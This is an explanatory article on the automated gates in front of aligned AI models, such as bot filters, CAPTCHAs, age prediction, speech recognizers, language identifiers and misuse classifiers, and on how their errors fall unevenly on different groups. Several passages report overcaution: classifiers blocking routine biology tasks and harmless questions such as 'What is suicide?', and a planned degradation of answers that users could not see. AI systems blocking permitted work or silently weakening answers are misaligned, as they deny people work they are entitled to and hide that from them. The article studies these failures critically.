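# Upstream filters that decide whose input reaches an aligned AI model

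## The path from a person to an aligned model

A large language model generates text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next. Before offering a model to the public as an assistant, a company trains it further to give helpful answers and avoid harm, a process known as alignment. People's words usually pass through other automated systems before they reach the aligned model: filters that try to keep out bots, programs that estimate a user's age, speech recognizers, language identifiers, and screens for abusive or dangerous requests. All of these systems make errors, which affect some people far more often than others.

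The *core model* is the aligned model that produces the answer. A *gate* is any automated component that acts before the core model and can block, alter, delay or reroute a person's input. The *pipeline* is the chain from the person's first action to the answer they receive, including the gates and the core model. A *legitimate user* is someone whose input the operator's policy would allow if the gates interpreted it correctly.

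A "group" that fares worse at a gate may be people who share a dialect, a language, a disability, an age, a place or an occupation. For example, a speech recognizer may fail people who stammer, and a misuse classifier may block virologists. Research on the fairness of generative models has mostly studied what the models produce. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that this is insufficient, because harm also arises where a model meets the systems around it. Their examples include courtroom transcripts in which a speech recognizer's errors become part of the official record. The argument applies equally to filters that come before the model, because an audit of the model's answers covers only the people who received one.

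### From the microphone to the answer

A person opens a health-advice service in a phone browser, presses the microphone button and asks how many paracetamol tablets in a day are too many. The service is imaginary, but real systems contain each of its parts. In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) built a similar system called CareConnect, a hospital booking assistant with a login, a speech recognizer and a safety filter in front of an OpenAI model.

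The bot check comes first, before the person types anything. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits in front of many websites, sells a widely used one. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the check uses inputs such as request headers, session characteristics and browser signals to produce a score from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). The website's operator decides how to handle each score. One set of sample rules from Cloudflare blocks visitors who score 1 and gives those who score from 2 to 29 a challenge they must pass to continue. A stricter sample rule blocks everything under 30 except known good bots. A person who scores 20 would therefore be challenged on a site using the first set of rules and blocked on a site using the stricter one.

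The account and age checks come next. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT estimates a user's age category from signals such as the topics the user raises, the times of day the user is active and how long the account has existed. An account that appears to belong to someone under 18 stays open but moves to a version with extra limits on sensitive content. The user receives an email and a prompt, and an adult can reverse the move with a live selfie or a government ID. When the evidence is limited, OpenAI defaults to the under-18 version.

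Speech recognition turns audio into a transcript. CareConnect uses OpenAI's recognizer, Whisper, and treats 1.5 seconds of silence as the end of a turn, so a speaker who pauses for longer in mid-sentence submits an incomplete question. A recognizer rarely blocks anyone, but it can alter the input, and later stages usually work from the transcript alone. Developers can avoid the transcript by using a model that takes live audio directly. OpenAI's *Voice agents* offers this option alongside a chain (speech to text, model, text to speech), which suits operators who want to keep transcripts or run policy checks before the model responds. LiveKit, which makes software for voice services, still recommends the chain as the default for most live products. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), which introduces a multilingual dataset of spoken health dialogues, reports that audio models still have trouble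 with long conversations in many languages.

A language identifier takes a recording or a text and returns the name of a language. It may run before the recognizer or inside it, since the recognizer needs to know which language to transcribe. The service can use the label to choose a translation step or a set of filter rules, or to reject unsupported languages. A wrong label can therefore lead it to apply the wrong step or rules, or to reject a language it supports. Input can also be mishandled when the service has no rules for its language. CareConnect's safety filter, for example, has patterns only for English and Arabic, so a question in French would match none of them and go on to the model without that check.

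The transcript then reaches the toxicity and misuse screens. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. A prompt above the configured level produces an error, and the application's developer decides what the person sees. The question about tablets could plausibly score as self-harm. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. Misuse classifiers detect requests for help with serious crimes such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that such classifiers run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and also cover files, search results and stored memory. Most flagged requests go to a less capable Claude model, with a notice to the user, which is called *fallback*. CareConnect's filter sends a fixed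 reply to any message that matches its patterns for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment advice, without running the model.

Whatever input gets through the filters reaches the core model, along with the operator's instructions and any documents the service has retrieved. Many services also screen the model's answer, but that check isn't a gate because it happens after the core model has responded.

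### What alignment training can reach

Alignment training changes the core model's parameters, and therefore how it responds to the text it receives. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) outlines the usual sequence. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a document generator, and post-training turns it into a conversational assistant, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people pick the better of two responses, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and those predictions serve as the reward in further training. The training has no effect on input that a gate stops, because the core model never responds to it. If a recognizer changes the text, the model gives a well-trained response to a different question from the one the person asked.

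Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, measured how transcription errors affect language models' answers. They had a synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions, added noise at seven levels, transcribed the results with Whisper and gave each transcript, with the relevant passage, to four language models. In the loudest noise, the models kept between 63 and 71 percent of their scores on the original text, a similar share even though they differed in skill. Warning the models that the question might contain transcription errors did not help. It barely changed the scores of the two larger Qwen and EXAONE models and made a third model clearly worse.

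In one example from the study, a single wrong character turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the first dynasty. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and today's leading models may guess better from context. But a wrong transcript can still read as a sensible question, for example if it names another drug instead of paracetamol. A model that took the audio directly did better at every noise level than a chain built on the same language model, and its lead was widest in the loudest noise. This is consistent with much of the loss happening in the transcript. Jung and Choi used one artificial voice, so their results cannot show how performance differs between speakers.

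### Blocks and refusals

A refusal occurs when the core model receives a request and declines it, while a block occurs when a gate stops the request before it reaches the model. The person may see much the same message in both cases, but further alignment training can change only the refusals, so the remedies differ.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) distinguished filter blocks from model refusals by looking for the traces that each provider's filter leaves in the logs. The provider's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine biology tasks they sent to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4 percent. The second figure might have been higher without the filter, which removed many tasks before they reached the model. Retraining GPT-5.5 never to refuse routine biology would not have changed the 40 percent that the filter blocked.

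A smaller experiment shows how testing only the core model can mislead. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, sent 250 harmless prompts, many containing alarming words, to a small Qwen language model. They tested it alone and behind Jev, a model that returns the probability that a prompt is harmful. Without Jev, their software recorded 3 refusals, one of which was actually a friendly answer about pineapples. With Jev, 27 prompts went unanswered, and Jev had blocked 24 of them, including "What is suicide?"

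*Silent exclusion* occurs when a gate blocks, alters or downgrades a person's input without telling them that it happened or why. The fallback on Claude Fable 5 is visible, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable's answers to some AI developers in a way that was "not visible to the user". The company's help page now lists some AI development work among the topics that trigger a visible switch. A speech recognizer's mistakes are also silent unless the service displays the transcript.

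### Why operators use gates

Without gates, anyone who can write a script can use a service in bulk. Some people do this to copy a model by collecting its outputs, which Anthropic's classifiers screen for. Bulk use also costs the operator money. Hasan and colleagues put CareConnect's running cost at $0.0324 per appointment, so a script that made a million bookings would cost about $32,000.

Legal pressure also encourages companies to filter users, especially by age. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes that the European launch had to account for regional requirements and that seven lawsuits in 2025 had alleged that ChatGPT caused psychological harm.

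The core model also does not reliably refuse some harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says developers still cannot fully prevent their models from giving instructions for crimes, because users can rephrase a request or break it into innocent-looking steps. The report rates filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though filters need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. It suggests using layers of protection, so that one layer may catch what another misses.

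In the experiment with Jev, the Qwen model on its own answered 73.2 percent of 720 prompts labeled harmful. With the gate in front, only 2.4 percent got an answer. In a hand check of 40 answers from the ungated model, 34 were harmful. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter model is a weak baseline, and a gate adds less when the core model refuses well. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for an earlier model. Because that leaves about one in twelve requests, OpenAI adds classifiers and later detection, and warns that the extra checks can stop legitimate work.

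An operator may also deliberately accept many errors. Anthropic judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

### Counting the errors

A *false positive* is a legitimate user or harmless input that a gate treats as one to stop, and a *false negative* is a harmful or disallowed input that it lets through. Many gates produce a score and act when it is above a *threshold* (or below it, on a scale like Cloudflare's, where low scores mean bots). Jev gave "What is suicide?" a harmfulness score of 0.59, above the threshold of 0.50 that Cognetti and Krishnamachari had set. A threshold of 0.60 would have let the question through, along with any harmful prompt that scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

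The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a gate stops, and the false negative rate is the share of disallowed inputs that it lets through. The *pass rate* is the share of a group's legitimate users, or of their inputs, that a gate lets through unaltered. The counts below are invented. They are for a bot filter that can only block or allow requests, uses one threshold for everyone, and receives 1,000 requests from each group. Group A connects through networks that also carry a lot of bot traffic.

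| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests from people | 650 | 875 |
| People blocked (false positives) | 80 | 20 |
| Requests from bots | 350 | 125 |
| Bots let through (false negatives) | 30 | 45 |
| False positive rate | 12.3% | 2.3% |
| False negative rate | 8.6% | 36.0% |
| Pass rate | 87.7% | 97.7% |

People in group A are more than five times as likely to meet a block. Yet in one sense the filter treats the groups alike, because a blocked request has the same 80 percent chance of being a bot in each (320 of 400 in group A, 80 of 100 in group B). The gap comes from the base rate, the share of each group's requests that really are bots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the general result to Alexandra Chouldechova, who showed in 2017 that an identity ties these quantities together for any classifier:

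FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of blocked requests that should have been blocked, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

An operator could set a separate threshold for each group. In a simulated example from the same work, with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, lowering the second group's threshold made the two groups' false positive rates equal at about 27 percent, but only by stopping more of the second group's harmless cases. Raising the first group's threshold instead lets more harmful cases through.

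Rates can also differ between groups with equal base rates if a gate classifies one group's inputs less accurately. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, tested a maternal-health chatbot for India that answers risky questions with templates written by experts. They ran 150 questions in each of three languages, all based on the same patient profiles. The system wrongly escalated 24 of 180 routine questions (13.3 percent) and missed 31 of 270 that needed care (11.5 percent). Those totals reflect both the gate and a check on the finished answer, and the gate made only 103 of the 263 escalations. Among immediate emergencies, the system missed none in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. Differences this small could be due to chance, but base rates cannot explain them because the mix of patients was the same in all three languages.

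## Bot filters and human-verification tests

A bot filter starts collecting evidence before the page loads, using the request's internet address and its headers, short lines that give the browser's name, version and language. Scripts on the page then read details of the browser and device, check whether those details are consistent, and record how the visitor moves and types. The filter combines this evidence into a score. Depending on the operator's rules, a suspicious visitor may be slowed down, blocked, or given a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. At every stage, some legitimate users look like bots, often for reasons they cannot see or change.

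### Shared addresses

An IP address is the number that identifies a connection on the internet. Operators keep blocklists of addresses that have sent spam or attacks, and many also limit how many requests one address may send in a given time (rate limiting). Both measures treat each address as one household or office. But IPv4, the older addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that hand them out had run out of unassigned ones by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded with carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or even thousands of subscribers behind one public address. Subscribers do not choose this and usually do not know about it.

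If a site allows 100 requests a minute from each address, a single household will rarely reach the limit. But 500 subscribers who share one address will exceed it if each sends a request every four minutes, because together they send 125 a minute.

In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Giotsas and Fayed compared how Cloudflare's network treats CGNAT addresses, which many users share, with how it treats other addresses. They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 known CGNAT addresses, 180,000 addresses of VPNs and proxies (services that relay a user's traffic), and almost 900,000 ordinary ones, then ran it on Cloudflare's traffic. The median share of requests that looked automated was nearly the same for CGNAT addresses (4.8 percent) and the rest (4.7 percent). The mean was lower for CGNAT, at 7 percent against 13.1 percent, because some ordinary addresses carry only bot traffic.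 Yet CGNAT addresses were rate-limited three times as often.

Giotsas and Fayed attribute the extra limits to rules set by Cloudflare's customers, which catch many people's ordinary traffic when it adds up on one address. They found Cloudflare's own bot scores largely free of the bias. If those scores are right, a difference in base rates cannot explain this gap, though it produced the one in the invented bot filter above. The threefold figure counts addresses, and each CGNAT address serves many people, so the gap in people affected is probably wider.

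Many people are exposed. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of a major content delivery network, a company that serves copies of websites from machines near their visitors. The method works because the combined traffic of hundreds of households follows a smooth daily curve, while one household's traffic is jumpy. The researchers split each address's hourly request counts over three weekdays into regular waves. They classed an address as massively shared if the 24-hour wave was the strongest and the three strongest waves together explained more than 70 percent of the variation. They had to pool traffic from between 45 and 160 single-subscriber addresses to meet that standard.

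1.6 percent of active IPv4 addresses qualified, but they sent 41.1 percent of all IPv4 requests. The share was more than half in Africa and Asia, reaching 97 percent in Somalia and 92 percent in Ethiopia, compared with 32 percent in North America and 29 percent in Europe. These figures show where a badly set rate limit would do the most harm, but they don't measure actual blocking.

IPv6, the newer addressing system, has enough addresses for everyone, but less than a fifth of Africa's massively shared traffic came from connections that also had IPv6. A smaller remedy came in May 2026, when *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, Bush and colleagues, 2026) set out a standard way for network operators to publish the size of each customer's address block. In a December 2025 draft, Gasser explains that websites can't easily find this out, so they can block too wide a range and block several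 customers at once. Hsu and colleagues think wide adoption is uncertain.

People who use a VPN or proxy also share addresses, though by choice. Many of these services run on rented cloud machines, as do many bots. Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought half a million visits from sellers of bot traffic for *FP-Inconsistent*, and 83 percent of the visits came from networks on public blocklists. Blocking those networks will stop many bots, but it will also block employees whose company sends all its traffic through a cloud proxy.

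### Browser fingerprints

A browser fingerprint is the set of details that scripts can read from a visitor's browser, such as fonts, screen size, memory, time zone and languages. Venugopalan and colleagues bought visits to a website whose links they had given only to the sellers, so they knew that every request was automated. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, caught 55 percent and 47 percent of the 507,080 requests, respectively.

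Bots that disguise themselves often send details that contradict each other. A bot might claim to be an iPhone but report the screen resolution of a desktop monitor, or connect from an address in France with its clock set to Los Angeles time. Researchers turned such mismatches into rules, some comparing two details within one request and others comparing the same detail across several requests from one device. Adding these rules raised DataDome's detection rate to 77 percent and BotD's to 71 percent.

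The researchers measured false positives by giving students at their university a private link. The rules passed 96.84 percent of the students' 2,206 requests and wrongly flagged the other 70 or so. The researchers suspect that the flagged requests came from students trying out tools that disguise a browser. They call the rate low, but at that rate a service with a million human requests a day would challenge or block about 32,000 of them. The students were also an easy test of the location rules, since most of them were probably in the same time zone.

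The same team sent 300 requests using five privacy tools on a Mac, a Linux desktop, an iPad and an Android phone. The results for the new rules and the two commercial detectors follow.

| Tool | New rules | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari, uBlock Origin, AdBlockPlus | None flagged | Not reported | Not reported |
| Brave | Some flagged | 41% flagged | None flagged |
| Tor | All flagged | All flagged | None flagged |

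The Brave browser varies some of its details to make tracking harder. DataDome let through roughly the first ten Brave requests on each device and flagged every one after that. The 41 percent therefore depends on when the test ended, and a person who kept using the site would have met a challenge or block on every further request. DataDome advertises a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. If one visitor in 100 used Brave, which is about its market share, and DataDome treated them all as it did in this test, Brave alone would raise the overall rate to about 0.4 percent. BotD flagged no requests from Brave or Tor, but it also missed more than half of the bots.

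Tor hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. A website sees the address of the last computer in the chain, and that computer's location did not match the browser's time zone. Venugopalan and colleagues expect the rules to harm few people overall, since Tor has less than 1 percent of the market, but no Tor users passed under these rules. A VPN user who connects through another country can fail the same kind of check, and so can a traveler whose laptop is still set to their home time zone.

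Detection scripts also look for traces of automation software. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent four automated browser setups from a German data center to 10,000 popular websites. Of the 7,944 sites that yielded usable data, 46 percent checked for properties that only automated browsers have. Fifteen percent of sites blocked Chromium running without a visible window, compared with about 7 percent for the other three setups. All the visitors were automated, so these figures don't measure how often sites mistake people for bots.

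Of the 110 sites on the hosting company Akamai that blocked at least one setup in the test, 103 returned an error page with no sign that any bot-blocking product had stopped the visit. A person who gets such a page cannot tell whether the site blocked them as a suspected bot or its server is broken.

Researchers who run large-scale studies of the web seldom record these refusals. In June 2026, Gundelach and colleagues reported on 81 web-measurement papers published at leading security, privacy and web conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83 percent did not discuss blocking by bot detection and only 5 percent quantified it. Results in such papers may describe only the sites that allow crawlers. The researchers best placed to collect public data on blocking have also mostly not done so.

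### Behavior and puzzles

DataDome's script tracks mouse movements and clicks. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 is the most common challenge system. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) reports that when a visitor ticks the "I am not a robot" box, reCAPTCHA v2 checks cookies and browsing history as well as mouse activity, and shows an image puzzle to visitors who fail this check.

People who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, mostly navigate by keyboard and leave few mouse movements. Otherwise their setups are ordinary. In a July and August 2026 survey by the accessibility organization WebAIM (*Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*), 91 percent of respondents mainly used Windows and 52 percent mainly used Chrome. Whether filters penalize people for making few mouse movements is an open question, because Venugopalan's tests covered students and privacy tools.

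Searles, Prapty and Tsudik ran reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months on a university's real account-creation and password-recovery pages. The 3,625 users did not know about the study. The checkbox was enough in 80 percent of sessions and took 1.85 seconds on average, while sessions with an image puzzle took 10.3 seconds. Google does not reveal who gets a puzzle, so the researchers assumed that the slowest fifth of sessions had one. By that measure, first-year students got puzzles in 38 percent of sessions and final-year students in 13 percent, although some first-years may simply have been slow to click. Nearly all the participants were students, many of them in computing, and the researchers regard their results as optimistic.

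Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues tested more kinds of puzzle in an earlier experiment, reported in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023). They paid 1,400 people to solve ten challenges each and recorded how long they took.

| Challenge | Seconds to solve |
|---|---:|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 |
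| Arkose Labs games | 18–42 |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 |

Participants solved about 81 percent of the reCAPTCHA image puzzles correctly, and between 71 and 81 percent of hCaptcha's, depending on the difficulty setting. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Only 58 participants were 60 or older, so the estimate is least reliable for older people, to whom it matters most.

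Searles and colleagues ran a second study to measure how many people give up on CAPTCHAs. Of the 574 people who started, 174 (30 percent) quit before the end. People who thought they were testing account creation were more than twice as likely to quit as people who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Doubling the pay halved quitting in the first group but raised it by half in the second, which suggests that the numbers are noisy. The study had no comparison group without CAPTCHAs, so some of the 174 may have quit for other reasons. The result is evidence that many people will abandon a paid task that includes CAPTCHAs, but it is not an estimate of how many users a live website loses.

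In *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024), Reddy and Cheng surveyed 259 people. Only 28 percent said they always passed on the first try. Blurred images and look-alike characters were common complaints. About 68 percent found CAPTCHAs easier on a computer than on a phone or tablet, mostly because of screen size. Searles and colleagues found few significant differences in solving time between devices, but only 74 of their participants used a phone. If small screens make puzzles harder, many of the people affected also share IP addresses, since mobile networks carry most of Africa's massively shared traffic.

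### Blind and deaf users

People who cannot see an image puzzle cannot solve it. WebAIM called CAPTCHAs "by far the most problematic barrier" on the web in its *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, based on 1,539 responses gathered in December 2023 and January 2024. The respondents were volunteers and may not represent all screen-reader users. According to *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), published on the Luxembourg government's accessibility site (accessibilite.public.lu), sound puzzles can exclude deaf people, sliders can exclude people with limited motor control, and sums and logic puzzles can exclude people with cognitive disabilities.

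The usual substitute for an image is a sound clip with distorted words or digits, but blind users often fail this test too. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) cites an older study in which blind users solved a popular audio version about 46 percent of the time and took more than a minute on average. In another study it cites, 89 blind participants succeeded 43 percent of the time across several types.

Newer results are only somewhat better. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven deployed audio CAPTCHAs on 63 people, some of them with visual impairments. On average, 61.9 percent of first attempts succeeded. The noise and distortion added to block speech recognizers also make people fail.

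Better designs seem possible. *Moravec's Paradox* also mentions a test that asks users to identify everyday sounds, such as a crying baby, and blind users scored above 90 percent on it. Ding and colleagues built a test from speech reduced to a few pure tones, which people can still follow, and all 63 participants passed on the first try. They did not test it against attackers who had trained a model on such sounds, so its resistance to bots may not last.

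*When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026) describes two more tests based on quirks of human hearing. Participants took a median of 81.7 seconds to complete the two together and replayed 28 percent of the clips, a lower replay rate than for seven of the nine older schemes in the comparison. All 50 participants were native English speakers, so the results don't show how well the tests work for people who hear the instructions in a second language.

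Some people cannot pass a human-verification test even when it offers both an image and a sound clip. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 115 of the 1,780 respondents (6.5 percent) were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing.

### Benefits, costs and alternatives

Operators have good reasons to test for bots, which create accounts in bulk, post fake reviews, copy content and try stolen passwords on one site after another. Venugopalan and colleagues cite an estimate that bots make up about half of web traffic and that nearly two-thirds of them are malicious, though the estimate comes from Imperva, which sells protection against bots. They also see CAPTCHAs as a remedy for false positives, because a person whose browser looks suspicious can solve a puzzle instead of being blocked. A cookie can store the result so that the person does not have to repeat the test, unless they delete their cookies.

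Machines now pass many such tests, often faster and more accurately than people. How strongly a pass indicates a person depends on the ratio of the human pass rate to the bot pass rate. Reddy and Cheng quote an old design goal that at least 90 percent of people and fewer than 0.01 percent of scripts should pass, which would make a person at least 9,000 times as likely to pass as a script. If people passed 90 percent of the time and bots 45 percent, the ratio would be 2. For a group that passes only 43 percent of the time, like the blind users in the older audio study, it would then be slightly below 1, and a pass would be weak evidence that the visitor was a bot.

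Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude that reCAPTCHA v2 has an immense cost and no security, and that websites should retire it. They estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on it, by applying their students' solving times to about 512 billion sessions. Their claim of "no security" goes too far, because a puzzle still stops crude scripts and adds a small cost to every automated attempt. But that benefit shrinks as solving software gets cheaper, while people lose as much time as before. On this evidence, a puzzle is hard to defend as the only way into a service, and makes more sense as a second chance for visitors with a doubtful score, alongside a route that does not depend on sight or hearing.

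Websites can instead drop the puzzle and score visitors invisibly. Searles and colleagues found hidden CAPTCHA code on 12 of the 200 popular websites they inspected. Invisible scoring spares most people any effort and removes the direct barrier to blind and deaf users. The people it misjudges are those with privacy tools, unusual browsers or little browsing history. They may never learn that they scored badly, and they can't correct the score by solving a puzzle.

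Sites can also verify visitors with cryptographic tokens. An issuer checks a person or device once and signs a batch of tokens, and the browser later sends one to each site that asks. In Privacy Pass, an open standard for such tokens, the issuer can sign a token without seeing its final form, which makes it hard to trace the token to the person who received it. A site could also set rate limits per token instead of per IP address, which would help people who share an address.

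Tokens carry over the errors of the check used to issue them. If the issuer relies on approved devices, people with old phones or uncommon operating systems get no token, and if it uses a CAPTCHA, neither do people who fail CAPTCHAs. Proof-of-personhood schemes, which aim to give each human a single credential, often start with an identity document or a biometric scan, and exclude anyone who cannot or will not provide one.

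*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) replaces the puzzle with a thermal image, which it combines with traceable tokens. Of the 50 volunteers who compared it with reCAPTCHA, 20 had visual impairments, a larger share than in most such tests. But the study timed reCAPTCHA from when the challenge appeared and ThermoCAPTCHA only from when the user submitted the image, so the comparison leaves out the time spent capturing the image, which may be the hardest step for a blind person. The method also needs a thermal camera, which few phones or laptops have.

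## Language identifiers

Once a user gets past the bot filter, a service that handles several languages has to work out which one their message is in. Language identifiers rarely fail on long passages of standard text in major languages. They do much worse on short or informal messages, and on languages with little text online.

### How a text identifier works

Most identifiers use character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. For example, "the" and "ing" are common in English, and "prz" and "nie" are common in Polish. Babel Street's *Text Analytics Endpoints* describes a service that stores a profile of common n-grams for each language, builds a similar profile of the input, and ranks the languages by how closely their profiles match it. Identifiers based on fastText, an open-source text classifier, instead turn each n-gram into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training.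 They average the embeddings, compute a score for each supported language, and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The identifier picks the language with the highest probability if that probability meets a set threshold. Suppose a short message gets 0.62 for English, 0.21 for Dutch and 0.17 for everything else. The message is labeled English if the threshold is 0.50, but its language is undetermined if the threshold is 0.70. The service then acts on that result.

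An identifier assigns probabilities only to the languages on its list. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual training dataset, the widely used identifier CLD3 supports 107 languages, a common fastText model 176, and GlotLID 1,880. Identifiers often label text in an unlisted language as a related language that is on the list. They can assign the wrong label with high confidence, and a confidence threshold catches only the low-confidence errors.

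### Text that identifiers misread

A short message contains few n-grams, so one misleading fragment can decide the label. Babel Street uses a separate method for text of up to 140 characters. Longer text can also be mislabeled. For *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) collected web text in hundreds of languages. Half of the text labeled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times. Pieces of that word are among the most common n-grams in Oromo. Most of the text labeled Chechen was Russian with a space between every letter. Repeating letters within a word can also produce a wrong label.

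Many people romanize Hindi or Urdu, writing it in Latin letters. An identifier that learned Hindi from text in its usual script has seen few of the n-grams found in romanized Hindi. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification*, examined 909 tweets that their own identifier had mislabeled. In 328, it had labeled Hindi, Urdu, Tagalog, Telugu or Punjabi as English because the writers had romanized the language or mixed it with English. Another 374 errors involved closely related languages. One Bosnian tweet, the title of a recipe for chocolate biscuits, would be identical in Croatian, so no identifier could have determined its language from the text alone.

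Sentences that mix languages, known as code-switching, are even harder to identify. For *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) collected naturally mixed sentences in ten language pairs and took the two most probable languages from each of five identifiers. OpenLID had the best result, identifying both languages in 16 percent of Basque-Spanish sentences. In 37 of the 50 combinations of identifier and language pair, the figure was below 1 percent. The identifiers often found one of the two languages, with a strong bias toward dominant languages such as English. One label may be enough for some services, but a service that labels a half-Tamil sentence as English will apply English rules to all of it.

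One remedy is to treat a common mixture of languages as a language of its own. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, as a supported language alongside both.

Adding languages to an identifier's list also helps, and coverage is growing. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes AfroScope, a new project whose data cover 640 African languages. But each added language is another one the identifier can choose wrongly. *Automated Language detection*, the documentation for Sightengine's commercial moderation service, advises customers to list as few languages as possible because too many can reduce accuracy.

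### Rare languages

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are in a rare language. Its identifier has 99 percent recall for that language, so it correctly labels 99 of them. Its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, so it also gives that label to about 1,000 of the other 999,900 messages. Precision, the share of labeled messages that are in the language, is 99 out of about 1,099, or 9 percent.

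Caswell and colleagues give the general formula, where x is the language's share of all text, r is recall and f is the false positive rate:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

If half the messages in a test set were in the language, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.9 percent. A developer who tests only on balanced data will therefore miss the problem, which was severe in the web collection by Caswell and colleagues. For many of the less common languages, people who checked the text found that only about 5 percent had the right label, although the identifiers had scored above 90 percent on average in ordinary tests.

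An operator who judges the identifier by its overall accuracy has an incentive to drop the rare language. With the label in place, the identifier makes about 1,001 errors, consisting of 1,000 false positives and one missed message. If the operator removes the label and the false positives go back to their correct languages, the only errors left are the rare language's own 100 messages. Overall accuracy rises from 99.90 to 99.99 percent, while the share of the rare language's messages labeled correctly falls from 99 percent to zero.

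The harm from false positives depends on what the service does with the label. If it only offers a menu in the rare language, 1,000 people see a menu they can ignore. If it rejects the message, 1,000 people lose access because they were mislabeled, while only 99 people were labeled correctly. The operator could also require a second piece of evidence, such as a matching browser setting. If 80 percent of the language's speakers had that setting, along with 1 percent of the people mislabeled, the service would keep 79 correct labels and 10 false ones, raising precision to 89 percent. The other 20 speakers would still need a way to choose their language.

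A false positive rate of 0.1 percent is realistic. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) found average rates across 76 languages of 0.1 percent for GlotLID to 1.4 percent for CLD3. Newer identifiers have lower rates on some tests. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports 0.0020 percent for its identifier, UniLID, and 0.0027 percent for fastText. At those rates, the precision in the example would be about 83 and 79 percent. But the average depends partly on how many languages are on the list, because the same number of errors spread over many more labels leaves fewer for each. On a mostly English service, a language that closely resembles English, such as Nigerian Pidgin, will get far more false positives than average.

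### Scores on web text and tweets

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built a test from 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties and ran eight identifiers on it. More than 80 volunteers labeled the text, most of them language-technology researchers working in languages they knew. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged so that every language counts equally. Each score covers only the languages that the identifier supports. The clean text comes from FLORES+, a standard test set of professional translations.

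| Identifier | Clean text | Web text | Languages covered in the web text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| fastText | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

The table doesn't reliably show which identifier is best, because the identifiers cover different languages. GlotLID covers 28 more languages than CLD2, and many of them are hard to identify. When the score includes every language, even those an identifier doesn't cover, GlotLID scores highest at 60.4, and CLD2 scores 49.5.

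Every identifier did worse on web text. For many less common languages, the only available training text is religious, often the Bible, and has little in common with a web page or chat message. Lists and names also caused errors. GlotLID classified a line of English tags with football club names as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and a pepper mill's Spanish product title as Finnish.

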